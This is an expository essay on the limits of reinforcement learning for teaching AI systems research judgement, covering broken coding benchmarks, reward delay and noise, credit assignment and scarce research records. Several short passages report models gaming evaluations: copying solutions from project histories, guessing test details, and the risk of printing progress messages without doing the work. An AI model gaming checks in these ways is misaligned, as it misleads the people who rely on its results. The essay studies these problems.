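OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which tests reject correct programs. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems, from the benchmark's 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. For example, one test required a function to be named "get_annotation", so a correct program failed if it used another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the instructions didn't describe. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

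METR, by contrast, found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the 27 problems where it looked for one. The two results are compatible. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be common, and counted tests that could reject correct code. METR counted actual rejections of correct code, which a faulty test doesn't produce if the programs it rejects are also incorrect.

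OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best score on its public set of 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A separate audit, reported in a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

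Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that they accept incorrect solutions. OpenAI's automated review put these at 4.1% of the benchmark, and its human reviewers at 9.4%. Either way, nearly a quarter of all tasks are broken for other reasons, mostly because they require something the instructions leave out. If following the instructions were never enough to pass those tasks, a model that did only that could score at most about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so some models must have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or already known them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

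These benchmarks are for testing models, and companies seldom publish the tasks they use for training. But a company that built its training tasks from project histories would inherit the same faults. Training would then reward a model for guessing or remembering a name that the tests require but the task doesn't state, or for looking up the solution in the project's history. OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find these faults in a few hundred tasks, and doing the same for the hundreds of thousands that RL can use would be very expensive. It now has AI agents do part of this inspection by running the tests and studying how models failed them. The agents can do this because the code, the tests and the failed attempts can all be run again.

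## Why research results make a slow and noisy reward

A quick test can show whether the sparse-attention code works, but not whether sparse attention was worth trying. To find that out, the team has to train a model on scarce chips and wait for the results. The results depend partly on chance, and two experts may disagree about what they mean. Delay, cost, noise and disagreement each affect the training of a research model differently, and more computing power helps with some much more than others.

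### Delay

GRPO can't compare a group of attempts until it has scores for them. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes a model trained on machine-learning engineering, reports that a round took 97.0 minutes on average when training had to wait for every attempt in the round to finish. Training on each group as soon as it was ready cut this to 50.8 minutes. Even at the faster rate, the 10,400 steps that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would take a year. If each step had to wait a week for an experiment, they would take 200 years.

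Fewer steps may be enough, since strong gains often appear within ten steps, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on why RL works so well for language models. But the essay also describes a problem with continuing to train while slow attempts are still running. The model changes in the meantime, so a late score applies to choices that an older version made. Programs that learned Atari games could reuse old attempts freely, but language models often stop improving or become unstable when trained on attempts that are even moderately out of date. A month-long research project would be very out of date by the time it was scored.

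Delay can also bias what a model learns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model on tasks from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a program that runs for one minute and one that runs for ten. In a given period, training collects ten times as many scores for the fast program, so it has ten times as much influence on the weights. On one text-classification task, the model ended up writing only programs that ran in under a second, although slower ones did better.

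Yang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. With this correction and a system of partial credit, the small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that received no further training, by an average of 22% over 12 tasks. They used only tasks for which the small model had already produced at least one valid solution in 128 attempts. The correction removes the bias towards fast programs, but slow programs still take just as long to return a result.

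More chips reduce the delay only up to a point. A company can run more experiments at once and shorten some by splitting the work among more chips. But if it takes a year to find out whether a research direction works, a company that runs a thousand projects in parallel will still have no scores to learn from until the year is over, when it will get all thousand.

### Cost per attempt

Suppose that designing and testing one attention pattern takes 40 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). A group of eight attempts then takes 8 × 40 = 320 GPU-hours and gives only one group comparison. Training with about 5.3 million attempts, as many as were used to train R1-Zero, would take 213 million GPU-hours, or some 24,000 chips running for a year.

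Attempts take a lot of computing time even in coding. *PEARL* (2026) measured RL on software problems with a fairly small model and found that producing the attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even though that stage had four times as many chips as the training itself. Yang and colleagues trained the model separately for each Kaggle task, which took one to three days on eight chips per task.

A company that can't afford enough attempts has to use smaller groups, fewer tasks or fewer rounds. Each update then depends more on the chance details of a few attempts. If the one successful design happened to include an odd choice of test questions, training will encourage that choice too, and there may be no later attempts to correct the mistake.

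More computing power eases this difficulty, but the company training the model also needs chips for its own experiments. Smaller experiments need less computing power, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

### How much one score can teach

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn from pretraining and from RL with the same computing power. Ord measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, each token of text gives the model at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of the process. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for the whole attempt.

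Reasoning models were already writing more than 10,000 tokens per attempt. Ord guesses that an agent might write a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. RL would then provide less than a millionth of a bit per token. On month-long projects, he quotes Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." By comparison, an ordinary sentence of 20 tokens provides 60 bits, at 3 bits per token.

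Even one bit is a maximum, which the model gets only if it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the score carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For the illustrative groups of eight attempts at 40 GPU-hours each, this gives:

| Success rate | Groups with both passes and failures | GPU-hours per such group | Maximum information per group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
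| 50% | 99% | about 320 | 8 bits |
| 5% | 34% | about 950 | 2.3 bits |
| 1% | 8% | about 4,100 | 0.6 bits |

Ord cautions that such figures are only upper bounds on how much a model learns, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more valuable than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He guesses that the shortage of information mainly limits the breadth of a model's skills. RL can take a narrow skill far beyond human level, as it did with Go, but the program that mastered Go could not play noughts and crosses. If he is right, training on coding may improve research taste less than advocates of transfer hope.

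The essay on why RL works accepts Ord's arithmetic but argues that RL uses its few bits better. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every word, and most words have little to do with succeeding at a particular task, while a reward depends only on success. Its best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well than RL, even though imitation extracts information from every token of those attempts.

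*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment. They took a model with 7.6 billion weights that solved 76% of a set of simple mathematics word problems, and let training adjust only 13 numbers. RL raised the score to 91%, while imitating worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and imitation 84%. Morris and colleagues explain that when a model makes many attempts, the features that affect the reward repeatedly occur with high scores, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. Imitation has no scores to separate the two, so the model has to copy the irrelevant features as well.

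The model must have been nearly able to do the task already for so little adjustment to be enough. Morris and colleagues mention that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The essay likewise concludes that RL can't teach a skill that is many bits away from what the model can do, such as a language from scratch. Nobody knows how far present models are from expert research taste. The essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, which is reasonable for a word problem with a known answer. In research, the reward provides few bits, and those bits may train the model to do something the developer doesn't want.

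Written feedback could give the model more information than a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, whereas 1,024 tokens of written comments could carry about 17,600. The larger figure is a very loose upper limit, since a page of random words would reach it. Comments such as "train for longer before you drop the idea" could still give the model much more useful information than a 4 out of 10, if the writer had good judgement.

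In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord later used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that a company must increase computing power for RL 10,000-fold to get the same gain as from letting the model use 100 times as much computing power when it answers. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on RL are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

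A low but constant yield of information would increase the computing power needed for every gain by the same factor, so it would not by itself explain diminishing returns. Longer attempts could explain part of them. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing power grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing power allows only ten times as many steps. Moving from short coding tasks to long research projects would have a similar effect.

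### Noise

Two runs of the same experiment rarely give identical results, because training starts from random weights and processes its examples in a random order. Suppose a team tries two research directions once each, and the true difference between them is a quarter of the standard deviation of a single result. The better direction will come out ahead only about 57% of the time.

Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of announcing one when none exists (5% significance). The number of runs it needs for each direction is

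n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² ≈ 250

Each run would take 40 GPU-hours, so all 500 would take 20,000. If the difference were half as large, the team would need four times as many runs.

Training doesn't require this much certainty about each pair of attempts. A reward that favours the better attempt 57% of the time still moves the model in the right direction on average. But progress takes many updates, and noise also changes the weights along the way. GRPO makes this worse when all eight attempts are about equally good. It divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, so tiny chance differences count as much as real ones would.

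Enough computing power can average out noise of this kind, but not errors that always go the same way. If short training runs favour attention patterns that later fail in large models, 250 short runs will only make the team more confident of the wrong answer. A team also can't repeat a research direction 250 times, because a direction consists of months of choices by particular people who learn as they go.

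### One score for hundreds of decisions

The final score of a project also has to serve as feedback on every decision in it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, observes that a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a project involves 200 independent decisions, each of which raises or lowers the score by the same amount. By the formula above, training needs about 780 attempts with the good choice and 780 with the bad one to distinguish the effect of one decision from the variation caused by the other 199. The number of attempts needed rises in proportion to the number of decisions.

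The same set of attempts can provide evidence about all 200 decisions at once, which is why GRPO can work even though it gives every word of an attempt equal credit. But this requires the same choices to recur across attempts. They often do when a model tries one mathematics question many times, whereas research projects soon diverge. A team that widened the neighbourhood will never face the problems of a team that let the network choose its own comparisons.

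A more direct method is to go back to the moment before a decision, try something else, and see how the project turns out. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased measure of what the decision contributed if everything else about the situation is the same. With software, a company can often restore the earlier situation from a saved copy. But if a project takes 40 GPU-hours, spread evenly over 200 decisions, each restart repeats half the project on average, or 20 GPU-hours. Restarting once from each decision therefore takes 4,000 GPU-hours and gives only one noisy comparison per decision.

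Reading the records afterwards can't fully replace such experiments. Zhang constructs a case in which every attempt succeeds and the agent's choice always depends on a circumstance missing from its records. Those records can't show whether the choice helped or did harm. Similarly, the log of a successful project may show that the engineer checked her code first, but not what would have happened if she hadn't.

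Researchers have nevertheless found easier approximations. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-estimates the value of each step using the attempt's outcome. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its work as it goes and cites the turns it considers critical. Training compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then gives extra weight to the turns that seem to have mattered. This method beat the strongest earlier ones on difficult search questions and on tasks that involve researching a topic in documents. It still needs a group of attempts that includes both successes and failures, and a model with poor research taste may cite the wrong turns.

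Yang and colleagues gave partial credit for progress instead. A program that failed completely scored −10, and programs gained 0.1 for each stage they reached, such as loading the data or training a model. A separate copy of the language model inserted the messages that reported these stages, because otherwise the model in training could have learned to print the messages without doing the work. This partial credit teaches a model to finish experiments but does not measure whether they were worth running, since good and bad ideas pass through the same stages.

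### Disagreement about success

Suppose the team has unlimited chips and has averaged away all the noise. The new attention design is four times as fast, but it fails on questions that require combining information from distant pages. One expert calls the design a success because most customers ask about single passages, while another calls it a failure because the old model could answer the questions it now gets wrong. If the reward is the average of their scores, a design that divides the experts gets the same middling reward as one that both find mediocre. If the company asks only one of them, the model learns that expert's preferences. The team could measure how often the design fails by running more experiments, but that wouldn't settle how much the failures matter.

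Experts can also agree on what they want and still take a very long time to recognise it. A 2026 argument for this comes from the history of science. The ancient Greeks rejected Aristarchus's idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because nearby stars should then appear to shift position over the year (stellar parallax), and they saw no shift. The shift is so small that nobody measured it until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838.

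In 1543 Copernicus revived the idea that the Earth circles the Sun. On this account, his system was no simpler than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred one and predicted the planets' positions less accurately, so a reward for accurate predictions at the time would have favoured Ptolemy's. Copernicus's system did explain naturally why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it implied that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the Sun circled the Earth and the other planets circled the Sun, implied the same things. The great advantage of Copernicus's idea appeared only when Kepler and Newton built on it.

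Good judgement about what to try next can be just as hard to score. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had calculated. Mercury also strayed, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's path in 1915. Nobody could have known beforehand that the same reasoning would work for Uranus but not for Mercury. On this argument, big conceptual breakthroughs offer no easy reward for RL, and a community of AI scientists would need some members who stubbornly pursue unpopular ideas.

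Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves before Bessel confirmed it. They recognised the better theory through a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody has managed to write down. A model might learn some of that judgement from people, even if no one could have computed a reliable score at the time.

### Does the argument apply to machine learning?

Machine-learning researchers get answers much faster than astronomers did. If the sparse-attention team suspects that its network failed from too little training, it can train the network for longer and know within days. Many of the team's goals are also measurable, such as prediction error, speed and cost. If a pattern keeps failing, the team will soon have no other explanation left, whereas an astronomer who believed in Vulcan could always blame the telescope for not finding it.

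One sceptical view of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work that people can) holds that most research at the leading AI companies can be automated. On this view, the research consists largely of recombining known techniques to lower a model's error or raise its reward, building training environments, and doing mathematics that is not very deep. All of this work is verifiable, so there is no obvious reason why RL should fail to teach it. The same view holds that present methods will never lead to general intelligence, so AIs would quickly finish the research that remains within those methods and go no further.

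This seems right for tuning an attention pattern, although "verifiable" covers both a test that takes a second and an experiment that takes 40 GPU-hours. The claim applies less well to building training environments. A good environment makes a later model more capable at work outside it, and checking this requires training the model and testing it on other tasks.

For years most machine learning researchers neglected neural networks because other methods gave better results. A few people kept working on them, and neural networks overtook the other methods once they were much larger than anyone had expected to need. Computing power did for them what the telescope did for Copernicus's theory. A model rewarded for benchmark scores in those years would have learned to abandon neural networks, even though each experiment might have taken only hours. The history-of-science argument therefore applies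 to the decision to pursue ideas that only work at a scale nobody can yet reach, but much less to the weekly choices of experiment that make up most of a project.

### Control over exploration

Another argument from 2026 is that people worry too much about external checks. Scientists develop taste from noisy and incomplete feedback because they learn to evaluate their own half-finished work. On this view, an external reward only has to keep that judgement roughly accurate, but models lack control over what they explore. Training strengthens the abilities a model uses in rewarded attempts, so a model that only carries out other people's experiments gets no training in choosing them.

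The argument draws on a classic experiment by Held and Hein, in which one kitten walked around a chamber while another rode in a small carriage that gave it the same view. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. Pretraining resembles the carriage ride, since the model predicts text it had no part in choosing. The proposed remedy is to let models direct their own learning as early as possible, from picking a question to interpreting the result.

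R1-Zero provides some support, since it learned when to change its approach without a separate score for that decision. But its final answers had an exact check. The kitten that walked also had good feedback, because it saw the result of every step immediately. These cases suggest that control helps a learner use feedback, but they don't show that it can make up for a lack of it.

One way to test the idea would be to train two copies of a model on the same budget, one on projects it chose and the other on projects it was given, and then compare their judgement on new problems. The copy that chose its own projects would start at a disadvantage, because each attempt would include choosing the question as well as running the experiments. Each attempt would therefore take longer, cost more and contain more decisions for each score.

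## Why records of expert research are rare, and how they might be made

If scores for research are slow and noisy, a company could instead train its model to imitate good researchers. This requires research traces, but researchers mostly publish papers, which they write after they know how the project ended.

### What a paper leaves out

Suppose the sparse-attention team eventually lets the network learn which comparisons to keep, and the design works. In its paper, the team will probably argue that no pattern fixed in advance can capture the important information, but it didn't know this when it had to choose which two of four tests to run. A model trained to predict the paper's text practices justifying that choice after the result is known, but not making it, because the paper omits the other options.

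Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) call this loss the "Storytelling Tax" in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. An agent that can't read about earlier failures has to discover each dead end for itself. To estimate what this costs, the researchers analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Failed attempts accounted for 90.2% of the money spent.

Papers are incomplete even as instructions for implementation. PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, divides the work of reproducing 23 papers into 8,921 requirements. Liu and colleagues found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements. A reader can often recover a missing setting from the published code, but can rarely learn from it why the team changed its approach.

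### The records that exist

Other records show more of the process, but most are private or hard to use. The share of usable code histories given below comes from *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

| Record | What it shows | Who holds it | How much there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The final method, its results and a tidy argument for it | Mostly public | Millions |
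| Peer reviews | Experts' opinions of a finished paper | Journals and conferences, some of which publish them | Usually a few per submission |
| Code histories | Dated changes, including methods the team later removed, but seldom the reasons | The team, or the public if the team releases the full history | Usable for about 4% of papers at one large AI conference |
| Notebooks | Daily attempts and results, sometimes with reasons | The researcher or employer | Unknown, as most are private |
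| Internal messages | Arguments about what to try next and when to stop | The employer | Unknown outside the organisation |

Internal messages probably come closest to recording research taste. For example, a researcher might write, "Page 90 looks like undertraining, give it two more days before we change anything." Peer reviewers can also show good judgement, but they usually see a tidy version of the project, too late to affect its early choices. AI companies have their own researchers' messages but don't disclose whether they train models on them.

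### What code histories can teach

Programmers usually save their work with Git, which stores each set of changes, called a commit, with its date. Gong and colleagues started with about 15,000 papers from four years of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and found matching code for about 5,000. They then dropped projects with fewer than five commits before publication or less than 30 days of history, along with some others. That left 677 projects, and 599 of them had enough decisions to use.

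A language model read the commits in order and grouped them into 13,271 research decisions, such as adding a term to the training objective. Software rejected any decision that it could not match to the stored code. The teams later abandoned 11.5% of these decisions and replaced another 12.1%. Researchers probably change their minds more often than that, because an idea that a team rejects in conversation leaves no commit. Every project in the collection also led to a NeurIPS paper, so the collection excludes projects that teams gave up altogether.

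Gong and colleagues used these histories to test whether a model can learn to make research decisions from finished papers. They had one model turn 19 projects into written advice, which they gave to a second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The second model saw the first one, two or three decisions in each of 134 other projects and predicted the next. A judge model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for how closely it resembled what the researchers had done.

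| Source of the advice | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Finished papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Code histories in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| Code histories in the right order | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

Advice from papers helped at the start of a project and seems to have done slight harm after that. This makes sense if papers show what sort of project suits a question but not how to respond once results come in. Shuffling the histories removed most of their benefit, so the model learned something from the order of the decisions.

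Gong and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the histories. It kept getting better at predicting the wording of decisions, but its own suggestions stopped improving after three passes through the data. RL that rewarded similarity to the researchers' decision then raised the suggestions' score from 1.20 to 1.51. Similarity is only a proxy for quality, because the researchers later dropped or replaced nearly a quarter of the decisions in the collection, and a suggestion better than theirs could score zero for being different.

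### Could the shortage delay AI 2027?

One objection to AI 2027 is that records of long projects are too scarce for its milestones to arrive on schedule. The scenario's forecast relied partly on METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters estimated that a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects of about six months. The objection includes an estimate that such a project involves at least a million tokens of code, results, error reports and feedback.

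The objection holds that models learn to work at this length only from examples of similar length. A model trained only on three-word phrases would not learn to write a coherent page. The examples also have to show the work as it happened, including revisions and feedback, and hardly any public data does this. Models can't write the examples themselves, because they can't yet do the work. Companies would have to collect them by hand, which might delay the superhuman coder by a few years or several decades.

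There is little direct evidence either way about tasks this long. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that it thought would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

Suppose a company records 1,000 researchers who each finish four projects a year. After a year it has 4,000 traces. If each trace contains 15 decisions, the median in Gong and colleagues' collection, the company has records of 60,000 decisions. If each trace contains a million tokens, it has 4 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek's base model. Keeping only the work of the best tenth of researchers would leave 400 traces. Several thousand traces might be enough to fine-tune a model that nearly has the skill already, but they would be far too few for a method that needed as many attempts as R1-Zero's 5.3 million.

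A company can buy more hours of recordings by paying more people, but recording a long project still takes as long as the project does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. However, none of those recordings would show the whole of a project that lasted longer than four months.

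Forethought nevertheless thinks that AI progress will eventually accelerate, because AIs that are good at AI research could invent ways to learn from as few examples as people need, and could then learn other jobs quickly. This argument concerns the period after AIs have automated AI research. Forethought largely agrees with the objection for the period before that. It notes that data on coding are much more abundant than data on research taste, and accepts that the shortage might significantly delay automation if skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly. The threat to AI 2027's dates therefore depends on whether long tasks really need long examples.

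### Do long tasks need long examples?

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all h steps right with probability p^h. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with school mathematics problems, linked so that each one used the previous answer. The small model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved 68.5% of linked pairs and 39% of chains of five. It solved only 35.1% of the pairs and 3.6% of the chains, so keeping track of intermediate results was evidently a separate skill.

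RL on single problems raised the score on pairs only to 39.4% and did not help with longer chains. Training on chains of five from the start also failed, because the model almost never earned a reward. When Motwani and colleagues began with single problems and gradually lengthened the chains, the score rose to 58.5% on pairs and 9.8% on chains of five. A program made the chains from existing short problems, so nobody had to write long examples. The training also improved performance on harder competition mathematics.

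*R-Horizon* (2025) similarly found that training on single problems improved performance on linked ones only slowly, while training on linked pairs improved performance on both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern when models had to perform repeated operations on data structures. Models that learn short tasks don't automatically learn to combine them, but a company can sometimes build long training examples by linking short ones.

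These chains leave out the hardest part of a research project, which is deciding what problem to work on next. The attention team has to make that decision, but in the chains someone had already chosen every link, and a program held the final answer.

A reward at the end can take this approach only so far. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a theoretical model of training, that RL can teach a network to combine skills up to a certain length. Beyond that length the reward gives almost no guidance, but step-by-step demonstrations can help the network learn longer combinations. Records of experts would then be most valuable for the longest projects, which have the fewest records.

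Longer demonstrations are not always better, though. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model to imitate another model's command-line work, using demonstrations cut off at different lengths. Raising the cutoff from about 4,000 tokens to 12,000 increased the number of successful attempts from 78 to 111. Raising it further to 16,000 took 43% more training time and resulted in 110 successes. The model trained on the shortest demonstrations tended to stop too early, while the one trained on the longest tended to continue when it no longer needed to.

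Dang and colleagues did better, with 122 successes, by training on the short beginnings first and then on only half of the long continuations, those to which the partly trained model assigned the highest probability. That worked for command-line tasks, but the same filter might discard an expert's best research decisions if the model assigned them low probability. And 12,000 tokens is only about a hundredth of the million that a six-month project might involve.

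Models have become able to do longer tasks despite the shortage of public records. In METR's January figures, the time horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is still far short of six months. The shortage evidently didn't stop progress on tasks of this length, unless the companies had private records that made up for it.

### Paying experts to record their work

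The most direct remedy is to pay experts for demonstrations. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and adds that data companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to qualified specialists. A second banker can check a financial model soon after it is finished, but if a researcher demonstrating how to choose a research direction chooses badly, it could take a year to find out.

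The leading AI companies don't disclose how many research demonstrations they have recorded or bought, or how much these demonstrations improved their models. They can record their own staff, but other firms may refuse to sell them records of valuable work for fear of helping competitors. Forethought expects high prices or exclusive deals to overcome many of these refusals.

Keystrokes and code histories don't record a researcher's reasons. A spoken commentary could add them, but it might not be accurate, since people often explain a hunch with reasons they thought of afterwards.

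### Reconstructing the path from the result

A cheaper approach is to start from a finished paper or proposal and have a model write a record of the research that might have led to it. Guo (2026) produced 1,170 such records in *IdeaTrail*, with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. They cover searching the literature, checking claims and comparing ideas, and 688 continue to a full proposal.

The main difficulty is hindsight. If a model is told that the attention team ended up with learned comparisons, it will write a story in which the team is looking for them from the start. Guo therefore used two models. The first writes the trace one turn at a time without seeing the final proposal, and can only use sources from before a set date. The second is given the proposal and sends back any turn that reveals it too early, invents evidence or goes off topic.

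This removes obvious leaks, but it can't recover what happened, because many paths could lead to the same proposal. A model generates plausible wrong turns for the trace, rather than reproducing the ones an expert took. Guo calls the sequence of stages a design convention, not a claim about how every scientist works.

*Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (2025) compared models trained on students' real coding histories, on synthetic histories derived from their final programs, and on the final programs alone. The models trained on real histories best captured both the programs and the students' behaviour. This suggests that a finished product does not contain enough information to reconstruct how someone made it, but the students were still learning to code, so the result is weak evidence about experts.

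Real software projects are another source of long examples. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) links successive pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) into chains that show how programmers extended and corrected their work. Like other code histories, these chains contain real changes but leave out many of the programmers' reasons for making them.

### Traces made by AI agents

Agents can also do the research themselves and save everything. *Scientist World* (2026) collected about 6,400 hours of such work. The average attempt lasted 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments and 3.7 revisions of the idea. Several agents worked on the same problems, and each attempt comes with its measured improvement over an earlier published result. *Camyla* (2026) provides records of 2,865 coding sessions on medical image segmentation, the task of outlining structures in scans. They cover 22 experiments that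 failed to beat the existing method and 40 that succeeded.

A company with enough chips could produce many more of these traces, keep the most successful and train a model on them. The model would learn to make the better choices more often, but only from among the choices that agents already make.

Comparing agents with people could show what the agents lack. *TraceML* (2026) contains 4,465 histories of human work from 134 Kaggle competitions, and two AI agents also worked on seven of those competitions. It cites earlier findings that agents gain less than people from extra working time, which the histories might help explain. But Kaggle supplies both the problem and the score, so even the best competitors' histories show only how they chose experiments.

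### Logs of researchers working with agents

A researcher who works through a coding agent leaves a record without trying to. She types what she wants, the agent runs the experiment, and she reads the result and types what to do next. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes it possible for the first time to record the research process with almost no extra effort. Earlier efforts, such as journals for negative results, gave researchers more paperwork and little reward.

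Their system reads each conversation when it ends and extracts decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. It labels each entry according to whether the researcher proposed it, the agent suggested it, the agent carried it out, or the researcher revised it. An agent's suggestion stays labeled as a suggestion until the researcher explicitly accepts it.

Liu and colleagues tested how useful structured records of this kind are to agents that read them, not to models trained on them. Agents given records made from existing papers, code and logs reproduced 64.4% of results, compared with 57.4% for agents given the paper and code. On five open-ended tasks, records of failed attempts sped up progress but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying approaches that earlier agents had not tried.

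The main risk of training on these logs is that they contain much more of the agent's work than the expert's. Suppose a log is 50,000 tokens long and the researcher typed 500 of them. If a model were trained to imitate the whole log, 99% of the tokens it learned to reproduce would be the agent's code, commands and commentary. The researcher's decision to stop after the second failed run might take up six words. The problem is greater in *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026), which collects logs from GitHub's cloud coding agents, including failed sessions. These logs record which files an agent read and which commands it ran, but the person may have done little more than set the task and review the result.

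A company could train only on what the researcher typed, with the rest of the log as context. Labels like those of Liu and colleagues would make this easier, but they can't fully separate her judgement from the agent's. If the agent suggests three experiments and she replies "try the second", the log shows which of the agent's ideas she preferred, but not what she would have tried on her own or whether she agreed mainly to save time. The company could ask her to write down her own choice before she sees the suggestions, but that would bring back some of the paperwork the logs were meant to avoid.

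## AI judges and rubrics as a source of reward

An experienced researcher can criticise a plan before anyone knows how the project will turn out. If the sparse-attention team proposed to test its new design only on short texts, a colleague would object without needing to run an experiment or study records of how good teams work. A language model can make the same objection in seconds, and can review thousands of plans a day. A judge model might therefore supply the reward that research lacks. But its judgments have to be good, and they have to stay reliable once another model has been trained to score well on them.

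### From criteria to a reward

A company could simply ask the judge for a mark out of ten, but the judge would then have to decide for itself what matters in each plan. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared in July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge a list of narrower questions. The method has four steps:

1. A person or a strong language model writes criteria for one particular task and gives each a weight.
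2. The model in training attempts the task several times without seeing the criteria.
3. The judge model reads each attempt and scores it on every criterion.
4. The weighted average of these scores becomes the attempt's reward, and GRPO compares the rewards within the group, as it does with test results.

If w is a criterion's weight and s is the attempt's score on it, the reward is

R = Σ w·s / Σ w

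A judge might score one plan for the sparse-attention project like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the new design on questions that combine distant pages | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Explains how to tell a bad pattern from too little training | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Estimates the computing time | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is (3 + 1 + 0) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.67. The same formula works for a unit test, which is a rubric with one criterion. A rubric with more criteria helps on hard tasks, because eight plans that an expert would reject can still meet different numbers of criteria.

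Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using reference answers as a guide. A small model trained on these rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, than a model trained on plain marks out of ten, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The science result is smaller but more trustworthy because those questions have known answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini judged the medical conversations in both training and testing.

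The weighted average was not the best way to use a rubric. The model did slightly better when the judge read all the criteria and then gave one overall mark. The information available to the judge seems to have mattered more, as a further comparison on HealthBench suggests:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
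| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics were about as useful as the human ones, as long as the model had a good answer to work from. An open research question has no such answer, but a finished paper contains one team's answer to a question that was open when the team started.

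### Training a model to plan research

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) turned papers into training tasks. The model learned to write a plan for a given research goal. The training covered the design of experiments but not the choice of a problem, since people still had to decide whether the goal was new and worth pursuing.

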